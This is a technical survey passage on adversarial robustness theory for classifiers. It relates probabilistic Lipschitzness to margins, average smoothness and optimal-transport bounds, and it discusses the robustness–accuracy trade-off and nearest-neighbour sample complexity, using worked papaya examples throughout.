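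PL and the cluster assumption can also hold together. When middling papayas are rare, with density 4|x − 1/2|, the places with density at least ℓ form one cluster on each side of the cut-off, however small ℓ is. Here φ(λ) = 4λ². This example also fits another common reading of the cluster assumption, mentioned by Rigollet, that the decision boundary should lie where data are sparse. A φ that shrinks faster than linearly is a sign that data thin out near the boundary, though PL in general doesn't require this.

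### Average smoothness

The remaining relative of PL comes from work on predicting real numbers instead of labels. Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich (2020), in *Functions with average smoothness*, start from the slope of a function f at a single point:

Λ(x) = the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)| / ‖x − y‖ over all other points y.

The Lipschitz constant is a function's largest slope between any two points, so one badly placed pair can make it huge. Ashlagi and colleagues instead average the local slope Λ(x) over random data points. Their strong average is the mean of Λ(x). Their weak average is the largest value of t · Pr[Λ(x) ≥ t] over all t > 0, and it never exceeds the strong average.

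One of their examples is a step from 0 to 1 with a small gap in the data around the step. Suppose the data is uniform on [0, 0.49] and [0.51, 1], with f = 0 on the left and f = 1 on the right. The Lipschitz constant is 1/0.02 = 50. Their formula gives a strong average of about 6.6, and the weak average works out at about 2. As the gap shrinks to zero, the Lipschitz constant and the strong average both go to infinity, but the weak average stays at 2.

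The weak average translates directly into PL. In Urner's general definition, φ(λ) is the probability that the slope of p at x is above 1/λ, if we ignore ties and events of probability zero. A weak average of at most L for the function p is therefore the same condition as

φ(λ) ≤ L · λ for every λ.

Ashlagi and colleagues stress how much their notion differs from PL, and they do use it differently. PL is an assumption about an unknown distribution, while they compute the average slope of candidate functions on a sample and look for one that fits well and keeps that slope within a set limit.

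They also explain why they do not average over both points of a pair. If x and y are uniform on [0, 1], a function that equals 1 at finitely many points and 0 elsewhere is almost surely 0 at both x and y, so its average slope over pairs is zero. But such functions can match any labels on any sample, so an average of zero does not indicate how well they generalise. The random-pair version of PL failed against an adversary for a similar reason.

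A bound on the weak average limits how often an adversary can change a real-valued prediction by a given amount. Suppose f is defined everywhere the adversary can reach and has weak average at most L. Moving x by at most r changes f(x) by at most r · Λ(x), so a change of c or more requires Λ(x) ≥ c/r, which has probability at most Lr/c. For example, with L = 2 and r = 0.001, the adversary can change the prediction by 0.1 or more on at most 2% of points. For deterministic labels known only on the data's support, the earlier inequality Φ(r) ≤ φ(2r) gives B ≤ 2Lr. This argument does not apply to noisy labels, because φ does not bound Φ for them.

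Hanneke, Kontorovich and Kornowski (2023), in *Near-optimal learning with average Hölder smoothness*, extend the definition by dividing by ‖x − y‖^β instead, for some β between 0 and 1. For deterministic labels, a weak average of at most L then means φ(λ) ≤ L · λ^β. This allows for data concentrated near the boundary. If the density of softness is proportional to 1/√|x − 1/2|, then φ(λ) = √(2λ). No linear bound holds near zero, but the Hölder bound holds with β = 1/2 and L = √2. More of the data is then open to attack, since φ(0.01) is about 0.14, compared with 0.02 for uniform softness.

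### The conditions side by side

The bounds on B in the table assume deterministic labels. For comparison, PL itself gives B ≤ φ(2r).

| Condition | What it restricts | Relation to PL | Benchmark error B at radius r |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-separation | Labels and input density together | Special case: φ(λ) = 0 up to 2r | Zero |
| Linear margin γ | Labels and density, plus the shape of the boundary | Implies φ(λ) = 0 up to 2γ; the converse fails | Zero if r ≤ γ, even among linear classifiers |
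| Tsybakov noise condition | Labels only | Neither implies the other when labels are noisy | No guarantee |
| Geometric noise exponent α | Labels and density together | Equivalent to φ(λ) ≤ C · λ^(αd) when labels are deterministic | At most a constant times r^(αd) |
| Cluster assumption (Rigollet) | Labels and density together | Neither implies the other | No guarantee unless differently labelled clusters are at least 2r apart; then at most the probability outside the clusters |
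| Weak average smoothness L | Labels and density together | Equivalent to φ(λ) ≤ L · λ | At most 2Lr |

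## How small can the robust error be when the assumption holds?

PL limits the benchmark error B, taken over all possible classifiers. To find such a limit, it is enough to find one classifier that does well, and the canonical classifier is the natural candidate. With deterministic labels, its robust risk is exactly Φ(r), because it fails only when the adversary moves a point across its boundary. Together with the earlier inequality Φ(r) ≤ φ(2r), this gives

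B ≤ Φ(r) ≤ φ(2r).

For the uniform papayas with a cut-off at 1/2 and r = 0.01, the canonical classifier has a robust risk of 2%, and more data does not reduce it. If we knew φ but not how the data fill the space, we could guarantee only that the risk is at most φ(0.02), which is 4%. If papayas near the cut-off are rare, with density 4|x − 1/2|, the robust risk is 4r², or 0.04%.

For noisy labels, Chowdhury and Urner show that the canonical classifier's robust risk is at most its ordinary error plus Φ(r). The actual robust risk can be lower than this bound, because the adversary gains nothing at a point the classifier already gets wrong. In the earlier example with p(x) = x and r = 0.02, the bound is 0.29 and the actual robust risk is 0.2704.

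### Pairing points with different labels

None of this rules out a classifier with error below 2% on the uniform papayas. To rule one out, we need an argument that covers every classifier.

If two points with different labels are at most 2r apart, the adversary can move them to the same place, so every classifier fails on at least one of them, as in the two-point example. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, extended this to whole distributions. Suppose we can pair points of label 0 with total probability m with points of label 1 with the same total probability, so that the points in each pair are at most 2r apart. The paired points have total probability 2m, and every classifier fails on at least half of that, so its robust risk is at least m.

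For the uniform papayas with r = 0.01, we can pair each papaya between 0.48 and 0.50 with the one that is 0.02 softer, which lies between 0.50 and 0.52. Each range has probability 0.02, so every classifier has a robust risk of at least 2%. The canonical classifier achieves this minimum, and B is exactly 2%.

The floor depends on how the papayas are paired. The better pairing matches papayas right next to the cut-off with papayas 0.02 away on the other side. Pairing papayas that are equally far from the cut-off, such as 0.495 with 0.505, gives a floor of just 1%, because only papayas within 0.01 of the cut-off have a partner close enough.

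### Why the best pairing gives the exact answer

Finding the best pairing is a problem in optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies how to move one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here, matching two points costs 0 if they are at most 2r apart and 1 otherwise. Let D be the lowest possible average cost of matching all of class 0 with all of class 1. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that if the classes are equally likely,

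B = (1 − D) / 2.

In the papaya example, the best pairing covers 4% of each class at no cost, so D = 0.96 and B = 0.02.

The best pairing gives the exact value of B, not just a lower bound, and the reason is fairly simple for finitely many equally likely points. Suppose we draw a line between every two differently labelled points that are at most 2r apart. Any classifier fails on at least one end of each line, so the points on which it fails touch every line. Conversely, if we delete any set of points that touches every line, the remaining points of different classes are more than 2r apart, so a classifier that copies the label of the nearest remaining point is safe on all of them. B is therefore the size of the smallest set that touches every line, as a fraction of all the points. By the König–Egerváry theorem, a classical result about graphs with two sides, this smallest set has as many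 points as the largest pairing has pairs. Bhagoji and colleagues note that their theorem is essentially this one when the space is finite.

The argument also shows that B is the smallest probability mass one must delete to leave the two classes 2r apart. Apart from ties at exactly 2r, this holds for general distributions too, and it connects B to the hard margins discussed earlier.

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, used a theorem of Strassen to give a shorter proof of the formula for B. The theorem also gives a way to check that a pairing is the best one. For any set A of places, every pairing leaves unmatched at least the share of class 1 that lies in A minus the share of class 0 that lies within 2r of A. The best choice of A gives D exactly. In the papaya example, if A is everything softer than 1/2, it contains all of class 1, but only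 4% of class 0 lies within 0.02 of it, so at least 96% must stay unmatched.

Pydi and Jog also have a theorem about two uniform distributions that covers this example. As printed, it gives a lowest robust risk of 4% because it omits the factor of 1/2 in their general formula. With that factor, the value D = 0.96 from their proof gives 2%.

When one class is rarer than the other, some of the common class is left unpaired. Pydi and Jog (2022) proved in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that the best pairing still gives the exact answer. In this case, B is the largest amount of the rarer class that we can pair with points of the common class at most 2r away. It cannot exceed the rarer class's total probability, because a classifier that always gives the common label fails only on the rarer class.

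The pairing argument also works with noisy labels, because two examples with different labels can be paired even if they are at the same point. Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions on the line, with standard deviation 1 and means 4 apart. Without an adversary, the best classifier switches labels halfway between the means and has an error of 2.3%. Pydi and Jog (2019) show that this classifier remains the best for every r below 2. Its robust risk is 6.7% at r = 0.5 and 15.9% at r = 1. Once r reaches 2, the adversary can make the two classes look identical, and every classifier has a robust risk of at least 50%. Bhagoji and colleagues proved a more general version for normal distributions in any number of dimensions.

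### When another classifier beats the canonical one

The canonical classifier was the best possible for the uniform papayas, but it isn't for every distribution. Suppose the papayas are concentrated around the cut-off, with density proportional to 1/√|x − 1/2|, so that φ(λ) = √(2λ). At r = 0.01, the canonical classifier has a robust risk of √0.02, or about 14%.

Moving the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.51 reduces the robust error to 10%. Firm papayas, which all lie below 0.50, are safe because the adversary can't push them past 0.51. The classifier fails only on the soft papayas between 0.50 and 0.52, which have a probability of φ(0.02)/2 = 0.1. The canonical classifier is vulnerable on both sides of the true cut-off, where papayas are densest, while the new one fails only on one side, over a range that extends to where papayas are less common.

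No classifier has a robust error below 10% here. We can pair each papaya at distance u below the true cut-off with one at distance v above it, where √u + √v = √0.02. Since the probability within distance u of the cut-off grows in proportion to √u, this pairing includes all the papayas within 0.02 of the cut-off on both sides. Partners are u + v apart, which is at most (√u + √v)² = 0.02.

The same trick improves the general bound. φ(2r) counts the points of both classes that have a differently labelled neighbour closer than 2r. To leave the classes 2r apart, we need to delete the counted points of only one class, and we can choose the class whose counted points are less probable. It follows that, for deterministic labels,

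B ≤ φ(2r) / 2.

This bound is a short deduction from the definitions, not a theorem from the papers above. It equals B exactly for the uniform and crowded papaya distributions. When papayas thin out near the cut-off, with density 4|x − 1/2|, it gives 8r², which is looser than the margin rate's bound of 4r². Someone who knows both Φ and φ can use whichever bound is smaller.

Even the best classifier sometimes has a high robust risk. In the 100-dimensional cube, where the label depends on whether an odd number of coordinates exceed 1/2, the canonical classifier's robust risk at r = 0.01 is about 0.87. The new bound is (1 − 0.96^100)/2, or about 0.49, which is only slightly better than guessing.

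No classifier can have a lower robust error than this. Any point with at least one coordinate between 0.48 and 0.52 can be paired with the point reached by moving the first such coordinate by 0.02 to the other side of 1/2. The two points have opposite labels, and the same move takes the second point back to the first. Every classifier therefore fails on at least half of the points with such a coordinate, which together have probability 1 − 0.96^100.

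This labelling is unusually erratic, but high dimension can also raise the minimum robust error for smoother labellings, through an effect called concentration of measure. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives explicit lower bounds on this error from the high-dimensional geometry of each class.

### Small robust risk without a small φ

If φ(2r) is small, B is small, but B can be small even when φ(2r) is not. The earlier example with 1% of bad papayas at a hundred isolated values suggested this, and it also happens when both classes occupy intervals.

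Suppose softness is uniform on [0, 1] and only 0.1% of papayas are tasty. The tasty ones fill 50 intervals, each 0.00002 long, centred at 0.01, 0.03, ..., 0.99. Every bad papaya is then less than 0.01 from a tasty one, and every tasty papaya is even closer to a bad one. At r = 0.01, both φ(r) and Φ(r) are therefore 1. The canonical classifier labels every unperturbed papaya correctly, but the adversary can fool it on all of them. PL gives no useful guarantee here, since even the halved bound is 1/2.

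Yet a classifier that calls every papaya "not tasty" has a robust risk of 0.001. It misclassifies the tasty papayas, and the adversary can't make it misclassify any others. B is exactly 0.001, because we can pair each tasty papaya with the not-tasty one 0.00002 softer.

φ is large here because the same few tasty papayas serve as differently labelled neighbours for all the rest. In a pairing, each bit of probability gets only one partner, so a class with probability 0.001 can't force more than 0.001 of robust risk. Splitting φ(2r) by class would have revealed this, since the tasty papayas contribute only 0.001 to it.

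PL puts an upper bound on B, but only a hard margin, with the classes 2r apart, makes B exactly zero. The difference can be negligible. The earlier distribution was r-separated except for two isolated points with a total probability of one in a million, so its B is at most one in two million.

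## How should the radius be chosen, and does robustness then cost accuracy?

In practice, researchers often choose the radius r by convention. On CIFAR, a standard test set of small colour images, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses the most common setting, which lets the adversary change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that researchers have picked perturbation sizes arbitrarily for each dataset, and proposes choosing the size at which attacks on a trained model reach a preset success rate.

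The choice of radius matters because training for a larger one usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. *SORA* (2026) presents a fast method of adversarial training, which trains networks on perturbed images. Networks trained with this method at a radius of 4/255 correctly classified 88% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 80% at 8/255 and 68% at 16/255. Researchers disagree about whether such a loss is inevitable.

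### The case for a conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs data for which robustness provably reduces accuracy. Labels are +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability 0.95. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean η times the label, where η is small, for example 3/√d. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label. But the average of all d has standard deviation 1/√d, so with η = 3/√d its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign predicts the label with more than 99% accuracy.

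An adversary who can change every feature by 2η can shift the mean of the weak features from η to −η, which makes them look exactly like those of the other class. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, so each feature has to change by only 0.06.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy then has robust accuracy of at most 19%. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of examples. A classifier with 1% error must get at least four fifths of these right, which means siding with the weak features against the strong one. The adversary can make the other 95% of examples look just like these, and the classifier then sides with the weak features again and is wrong at least four fifths of the time. That leaves at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. (A classifier that makes some of its errors elsewhere could save a few of the remaining 5%, but it would lose more than it gained.)

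A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without this adversary. Robustness therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by more than four percentage points here, and no amount of data would prevent this.

### When the radius suits the data

Chowdhury and Urner reply that such conflicts arise when the radius does not fit the distribution. They developed the argument further in a 2022 version, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, whose title is a reference to Tsipras and colleagues' paper.

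Let E be the lowest possible ordinary error and B, as before, the lowest possible robust risk. B is never below E, because a classifier's robust risk is never below its ordinary error. Chowdhury and Urner prove that B = E exactly when some classifier with ordinary error E has a margin area of probability zero.

If an accuracy-optimal classifier's margin area has probability zero, the adversary can't increase its error, so its robust risk is E. Conversely, suppose every accuracy-optimal classifier has a margin area with positive probability. On that area, such a classifier's ordinary error is at most 1/2 because it picks the more likely label, but its robust risk is 1. Its total robust risk is therefore above E. Any other classifier has ordinary error above E, so its robust risk is above E too.

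Few distributions have such a clean margin, so their next theorem uses the margin rate. Suppose Φ(r) ≤ ε. Let c be the canonical classifier and h any classifier with the lowest robust risk. Then

error(h) ≤ R(h) = B ≤ R(c) ≤ E + Φ(r) ≤ E + ε.

The robust optimum h thus has ordinary error within ε of the lowest possible. Since E ≤ B, the canonical classifier c has robust risk within ε of the lowest possible robust risk. With deterministic labels, E is zero and c makes no errors, so h and c disagree only where h is wrong, which happens with probability at most ε.

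PL gives a rule for choosing the radius. For deterministic labels, the margin rate Φ(r) is at most φ(2r), so any r with φ(2r) ≤ ε is small enough to keep the margin rate within ε. For uniform papayas with a cut-off at 1/2 and ε = 0.01, this rule allows radii up to 0.0025. Someone who knows that the margin rate is exactly 2r can use a radius of up to 0.005.

The data of Tsipras and colleagues fit this diagnosis. With η = 3/√d, a short calculation shows that more than 99% of points lie within 2η of the most accurate classifier's boundary, so the theorem gives no guarantee at that radius. Only about 0.1% lie within η/10 of the boundary, so requiring robustness to an adversary limited to η/10 would reduce ordinary accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.

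The theorem limits the accuracy lost to robustness but does not make the loss zero. For the papayas concentrated around 1/2, the best classifier at r = 0.01 was the cut-off at 0.51. It mislabels every papaya between 0.50 and 0.51, about 7% of the total, which is half of what the margin rate allows.

### Where the two optima part

With noisy labels, the two optimal classifiers can have similar losses and still disagree on half of the data. Chowdhury and Urner show this with points spread over two rectangles, but papayas can illustrate it too. Let softness be uniform on [0, 1], and let a papaya be tasty with probability 0.505 if its softness is above 1/2 and 0.495 if it is below. The canonical classifier switches at 1/2 and has error 0.495. At r = 0.02, its margin area has probability 0.04, so its robust risk is about 0.515. A classifier that calls every papaya tasty has a robust risk of exactly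 0.5, the lowest possible here. It disagrees with the canonical classifier on every papaya with softness below 1/2, yet its ordinary error is only 0.005 higher.

The example works only if the label probabilities barely differ across the boundary. For r below about 0.005, the canonical classifier has the lower robust risk again. Chowdhury and Urner state their version for every radius with a small enough margin rate, but it has the same restriction.

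When labels are deterministic, a radius slightly above the limit set by the margin rate can also make the optima differ on half of the data. Take two equally likely points with different labels, at 0 and 1 on a line, for which Φ(r) jumps from 0 to 1 as r passes 1/2. Just above that radius, a constant classifier attains the lowest robust risk but mislabels one of the two points.

However, the constant classifier is not the only optimum at that radius. If r = 0.6, a cut-off at 0.65 protects the point at 0 and still labels both points correctly. A robust optimum has to mislabel a point only if r exceeds 1.

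More generally, if labels are deterministic and some classifier attains the lowest robust risk, then at least one such classifier has ordinary error at most φ(r). This follows from a short argument and is not one of Chowdhury and Urner's theorems. Given any robust optimum h, we can construct a new classifier that uses h's labels within r of every data point on which h is safe, and the canonical labels everywhere else. The safe points stay safe, so the robust risk does not rise. The new classifier mislabels a data point only if that point is within r of a safe point with the other label, and such points have probability at most φ(r). For the firm and soft papayas with r = 0.3, Φ(r) is 1/3 but φ(r) is zero, so some robust optimum has perfect ordinary accuracy.

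For a fixed distribution, the optimal robust classifier can approach the most accurate classifier as r shrinks. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove this for two classes with continuous densities whose difference grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Within any bounded region, the two classifiers' label regions lie within a distance of a constant times r of each other if the boundary is smooth, and a constant times √r if it may have corners.

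This doesn't contradict the papaya example, in which the label probability jumps at the cut-off and the gap is small compared with r. It also doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues, because the theorem's constant depends on the distribution and their radius is as large as the difference between the class means. Morris and colleagues also extend the result to finite samples, but the number of examples may have to grow as fast as r^(−3d), which is 10^30 for r = 0.1 in ten dimensions.

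### One radius for every point

A single radius can be a poor choice even when the data are well separated. Chowdhury and Urner give an example with four equally likely points in the plane. On the left, (−1, 0.9) has label 0 and (−1, 1.1) has label 1. On the right, (1, 0.9) has label 0 and (1, 2) has label 1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 has zero robust risk for r = 0.1. But it passes only 0.1 above the lower right point, while a boundary that rose to midway between the two right points would be 0.55 from each.

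A boundary that steps up to 1.45 on the right would use that room, but its robust risk at r = 0.1 is also zero, so the two boundaries tie on this measure. At r = 0.5, the step would lower the robust risk. But the two left points are only 0.2 apart, so every classifier would then fail on at least one of them and have a robust risk of at least 1/4.

Handwritten digits show a similar pattern. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered digits by hand to change what people saw in them. Human labellers saw a different digit in 88% of the altered images when each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in 26% when the limit was 0.3. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that some pairs of classes are easier to turn into each other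 than other pairs, and concluded that a single radius for all the data may be hard to set.

### Letting the data set the radius

Chowdhury and Urner therefore propose an adaptive robust loss. For each data point x, it uses the largest ball around x on which the canonical classifier gives a single label. A classifier fails at x if it mislabels x or gives more than one label within that ball. The canonical classifier gives only one label within each ball, so its adaptive loss equals its ordinary error, and this definition removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

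Taken literally, this loss is very strict. If papaya softness is uniformly distributed and the true cut-off is 1/2, the ball around a papaya of softness 0.8 reaches down to 0.5. A classifier with its cut-off at 0.51 changes its label inside that ball and the ball around every other papaya above 0.51. It therefore has an adaptive loss of 1/2, even though its ordinary error is 0.01.

Because the learner does not know the canonical classifier, Chowdhury and Urner also define an empirical version. They draw a ball around each training example, with radius c times the distance to the nearest example with a different label. The classifier must assign that example's label to the whole ball. If c is at most 1/2, balls with different labels never overlap, so the requirements are consistent.

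With c = 1/2 and a dense sample of the uniform papayas, the ball around 0.8 reaches down only to about 0.65. The cut-off at 0.51 now fails only on papayas between 0.50 and about 0.52. If there is an empty gap between the classes, the balls around points at its edges still reach the middle, where the canonical classifier has its boundary.

The learner can also use the same balls to augment the training data. It draws a few random points from each ball, gives them the label of the example at the centre, and trains on the enlarged set. This could in principle reduce accuracy by placing wrongly labelled points where data fall. Chowdhury and Urner prove that it does not for the nearest-neighbour rule, if labels are deterministic and c = 1/2.

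Their proof chooses r so that Φ(r) ≤ ε and divides the unit cube in d dimensions into cells of diameter r/3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the cells that contain no training example have total probability at most ε once the number of examples reaches

n = (3√d / r)^d / (e · ε · δ),

where e is about 2.718. Now take a point x in any other cell, and suppose the rule gets it wrong. If a training example in the cell has a different label from x, that example is within r/3 of x. Otherwise x shares its cell with an example a of the same label, but the ball around some example b of the other label is closer to x than the ball around a is.

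Some point z in the ball around b is then within r/3 of x, and so within 2r/3 of a. The distance from a to b is therefore at most 2r/3 plus the ball's radius. Since the radius is at most half that distance, it is at most 2r/3, and b is at most r/3 + 2r/3 = r from x. In both cases x lies in the canonical classifier's margin area, which has probability at most ε.

Adding the two parts gives an error of at most 2ε, although the published bound is ε. The proof uses whole balls, and the authors say, without giving details, that it also covers random points drawn from them. The theorem bounds only ordinary error and does not show that the resulting classifier is robust.

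For robustness, the evidence is experimental. Chowdhury and Urner trained small neural networks on 1,000 points from each of five synthetic shapes made of curves or lines in the plane. They compared no augmentation, augmentation with various fixed radii, and adaptive augmentation with c = 2/3, which is larger than the theory allows. On a shape made of sine curves, the results were:

| Training data | Ordinary error | Adaptive robust loss |
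|---|---|---|
| Original points | 10.4% | 28.8% |
| Fixed radius 0.1 (the best fixed radius) | 7.1% | 16.9% |
| Fixed radius 2 | 20.8% | 35.2% |
| Adaptive radius | 3.8% | 14.0% |

Adaptive augmentation had the lowest adaptive loss on four of the five shapes, and the lowest or tied for lowest ordinary error on four. On six small real datasets, its ordinary error was always lowest or tied for lowest, but its adaptive loss was lowest on only two. These are modest tests of robustness, because the estimates of adaptive loss used ten random points from each ball instead of a search for the worst one.

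Other methods also vary the amount of protection from one input to another. Randomized smoothing, for example, adds noise to an input many times and chooses the most common of the resulting labels. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) attributes a trade-off between accuracy and robustness to using one noise level for all inputs, and describes several attempts to adapt the level to each input.

### Two related proposals

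Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, independently reached essentially the same canonical classifier. They replace the balls with regions that need not be round. The region around x contains every point closer to x than to any data region where the other label is at least as likely. For a uniform papaya of softness 0.8, it contains every softness above 0.65. They prove that the canonical classifier keeps its label throughout these regions without losing accuracy, and that no equally accurate classifier can do so on strictly larger regions around every point.

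Their learning results cover both accuracy and robustness and allow noisy labels. Even when a learner has to be right throughout slightly shrunken versions of the regions, its error must come close to the lowest ordinary error. For a vote among the k nearest of n examples, ordinary consistency requires k to grow without limit while k/n goes to zero. Their results also require k to grow faster than log n.

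This is because the rule has to be right everywhere in a region at once. As n grows, there are more separate groups of neighbours, so noise is more likely to give at least one of them a wrong majority. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that k of order log n fails for the papayas with p(x) = x. Where p(x) is near 1/2, labels are almost coin flips, so no fixed multiple of log n gives a large enough vote. Unlike Chowdhury and Urner's theorem, their positive result does not give a number of examples that is sufficient for a given error.

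*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) keeps the radius fixed but changes the target for the model, which outputs label probabilities. The usual robust error compares the model's output at the perturbed input x′ with the true probabilities p(x) at the original input x. This penalises even a model that outputs exactly p if p changes between x and x′, as it does when p(x) = x. The paper's alternative, SCORE, compares the output at x′ with p(x′), so a model that outputs p has zero error.

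The two errors are close when p changes little within the adversary's reach. Let C be the average, over random x, of the largest change in the true probabilities within distance r. If the comparisons use a proper distance between probabilities, Pang and colleagues prove that

|usual robust error − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ usual robust error + C.

Pushing the usual error below C therefore forces SCORE above zero, because the model's predictions then vary less between nearby points than the true labels do. If labels are deterministic, the data fill the space, and the distance between opposite labels is 1, then C equals φ(r). In that case, the choice between the two definitions matters little when φ(r) is small.

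SCORE is hard to minimise because the learner does not know p, so Pang and colleagues replaced one standard training loss with squared error. For a large network trained with a million extra generated images, accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images rose from 86.0% to 88.1%, and accuracy under attack at radius 8/255 rose from 60.7% to 61.5%. Accuracy under attack is still far below accuracy on unperturbed images, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off can remain when data are limited. Their tests assume that the most likely true label never changes within the radius. Under that assumption the old and new measures count the same mistakes, so the improvement comes from the training method, not a more lenient test.

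### The attacker's radius

A radius set by the data may not match what an attacker can do. If a seller can shift softness by 0.02, the canonical classifier for uniform papayas has an adaptive loss of zero, but the seller can still fool it on 4% of them. In the two-point example, the canonical classifier also has an adaptive loss of zero, but its robust risk is 1. The adaptive loss leaves out failures that come from the data themselves, but someone defending a system against fraud has to count them. The adaptive loss can also be too strict, because far from the boundary it requires a constant label over distances that no attacker could cover.

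The usual fixed radius is not necessarily more realistic than one that follows the data. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points to a lack of concrete security scenarios that limit an attacker to small perturbations. It recommends that researchers either model realistic attackers or give another specific reason for studying small changes. Chowdhury and Urner's aim of deciding when a change of label is justified is one such reason, and a radius that follows the data suits it. When a real attacker's limits determine r, researchers cannot choose it freely, and the margin rate instead gives an upper bound on how much ordinary accuracy the best defence must lose.

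## How much data does a nearest-neighbour learner need?

A small benchmark error is useful only if a learner can get close to it with a realistic number of examples. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is natural to try under PL, but bounds based on the VC dimension do not cover it. In *The sample complexity of agnostic learning under deterministic labels*, Ben-David and Urner (2014) discuss its error rates when labels are deterministic and the data are well behaved. Below, we assume deterministic labels except where we discuss noise, use Euclidean distance unless stated otherwise, and ignore ties.

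### Counting cells

Without an adversary, the bound under PL has a short proof. Suppose the data lie in the unit cube in d dimensions. Cut the cube into N cells of diameter at most ρ, draw m training examples, and take a random test point x.

If x's cell contains an example, the nearest example to x is at most ρ away. The rule then errs only if that example has a different label from x, which makes x one of the points counted in φ(ρ). If x's cell is empty, we count x as an error whether or not the rule labels it correctly.

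That leaves the total probability of the empty cells. A cell with probability p stays empty with probability (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm), so it adds at most p · e^(−pm) to the expected total. This is largest when p = 1/m, where it equals 1/(e·m). Adding up all N cells gives

expected error ≤ φ(ρ) + N/(e·m).

A cell of diameter ρ has sides of length ρ/√d, so N is about (√d/ρ)^d. Choosing ρ with φ(ρ) ≤ ε/2 and drawing 2N/(e·ε·δ) examples is enough to guarantee an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Chowdhury and Urner counted cells the same way for their theorem on adaptive augmentation.

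The bound can be very loose. For uniformly distributed papayas with a cut-off at 1/2, with 200 cells of length 0.005, φ(ρ) is 1%, and about 7,400 examples bring the second term down to 1%, so the bound is 2%. But the rule's boundary lies midway between the two examples on either side of the true cut-off, so its expected error with that many examples is only about 0.007%. The proof counts every empty cell as a loss, even though points in an empty cell far from the boundary still get the right label from the nearest example in another cell.

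### Adding the adversary

The same argument extends to the adversarial case with one more use of the triangle inequality. This extension is derived here and is not a published theorem about PL.

Suppose x's cell contains an example a, and the adversary moves x to some z at most r away. Then a is at most r + ρ from z. The nearest example to z, call it b, is at least as close, so b is at most 2r + ρ from x. If the rule gives z the wrong label, b has a different label from x, and x is counted in φ(2r + ρ). Treating empty cells as before,

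expected robust risk ≤ φ(2r + ρ) + N/(e·m).

For example, suppose papayas have a softness and a weight, both scaled from 0 to 1, and are spread uniformly over the unit square. Only softness affects taste, with a cut-off at 1/2, so φ(λ) = 2λ. With r = ρ = 0.01, the first term is φ(0.03), or 6%. There are about 20,000 cells, so it takes about 740,000 examples to bring the second term down to 1%.

In ten dimensions, with taste still depending only on softness, the first term is unchanged but there are about 10^25 cells. Bringing the second term down to 1% would take about 4 × 10^26 examples. Coarser cells, with ρ = 0.1, would still number 10^15 and would raise the first term to 24%.

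The bound never falls below φ(2r), which is 4% here, no matter how many examples there are. But on uniform data the nearest-neighbour rule approaches the canonical classifier, whose robust risk is 2%.

Knowing more about where the data fall helps with both terms. If papayas are uniform over the square and the adversary must stay inside it, about 293,000 examples are enough to have at least one in every cell with probability 99%. The example nearest to z is then at most ρ from z, and so at most r + ρ from x. The robust risk is at most φ(0.02), or 4%, with fewer than half as many examples as before.

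*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) proves a related theorem, without using PL, for a vote among the k nearest examples, for any fixed k. The theorem applies to points x such that, wherever the adversary moves x, the smallest ball of probability p around the new position contains only data with x's label. Once p is above roughly (k + d·log m)/m, every ball of probability p very likely contains at least k examples, so the vote is right wherever the adversary moves x.

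This gives a bound in terms of φ. A point x has the required property if its cell has probability at least p and no point with a different label lies within 2r + ρ of it. Cells with probability below p have total probability below N·p, so the robust risk is at most φ(2r + ρ) + N·p. This bound is worse than the one above by a logarithmic factor, but it holds with high probability, not just on average.

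### Which local methods converge on separated data

If the data are r-separated with a small extra margin, the first term vanishes for small enough ρ and the robust risk of the nearest-neighbour rule goes to zero. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, show that other methods can fail to be robust on such data, even if their ordinary error always converges to the lowest possible value.

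Their counterexample is the histogram classifier, which repeatedly splits the space into smaller boxes and takes a majority vote in each. Suppose two classes are equally likely, one uniform on [0, 0.25) and the other uniform on (0.5, 1]. The box from 0.25 to 0.5 never contains any examples, so the classifier gives it a default label, here that of the upper class. The classifier makes no errors on unperturbed data, but an adversary with r = 0.1 can push every point between 0.15 and 0.25 into the empty box, so the robust risk is 20%. More data do not reduce this risk, because the box stays empty.

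Nearest-neighbour classifiers avoid this because they give each point in the gap between classes the label of the closer class. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that on r-separated data, the robust risk of a vote among k neighbours goes to zero at every radius below r as the number of examples n grows, provided k/n goes to zero, which allows even k = 1. Kernel classifiers, in which every example votes with a weight that falls with distance, also reach zero robust risk in the limit if the weight falls faster than any power of the distance.

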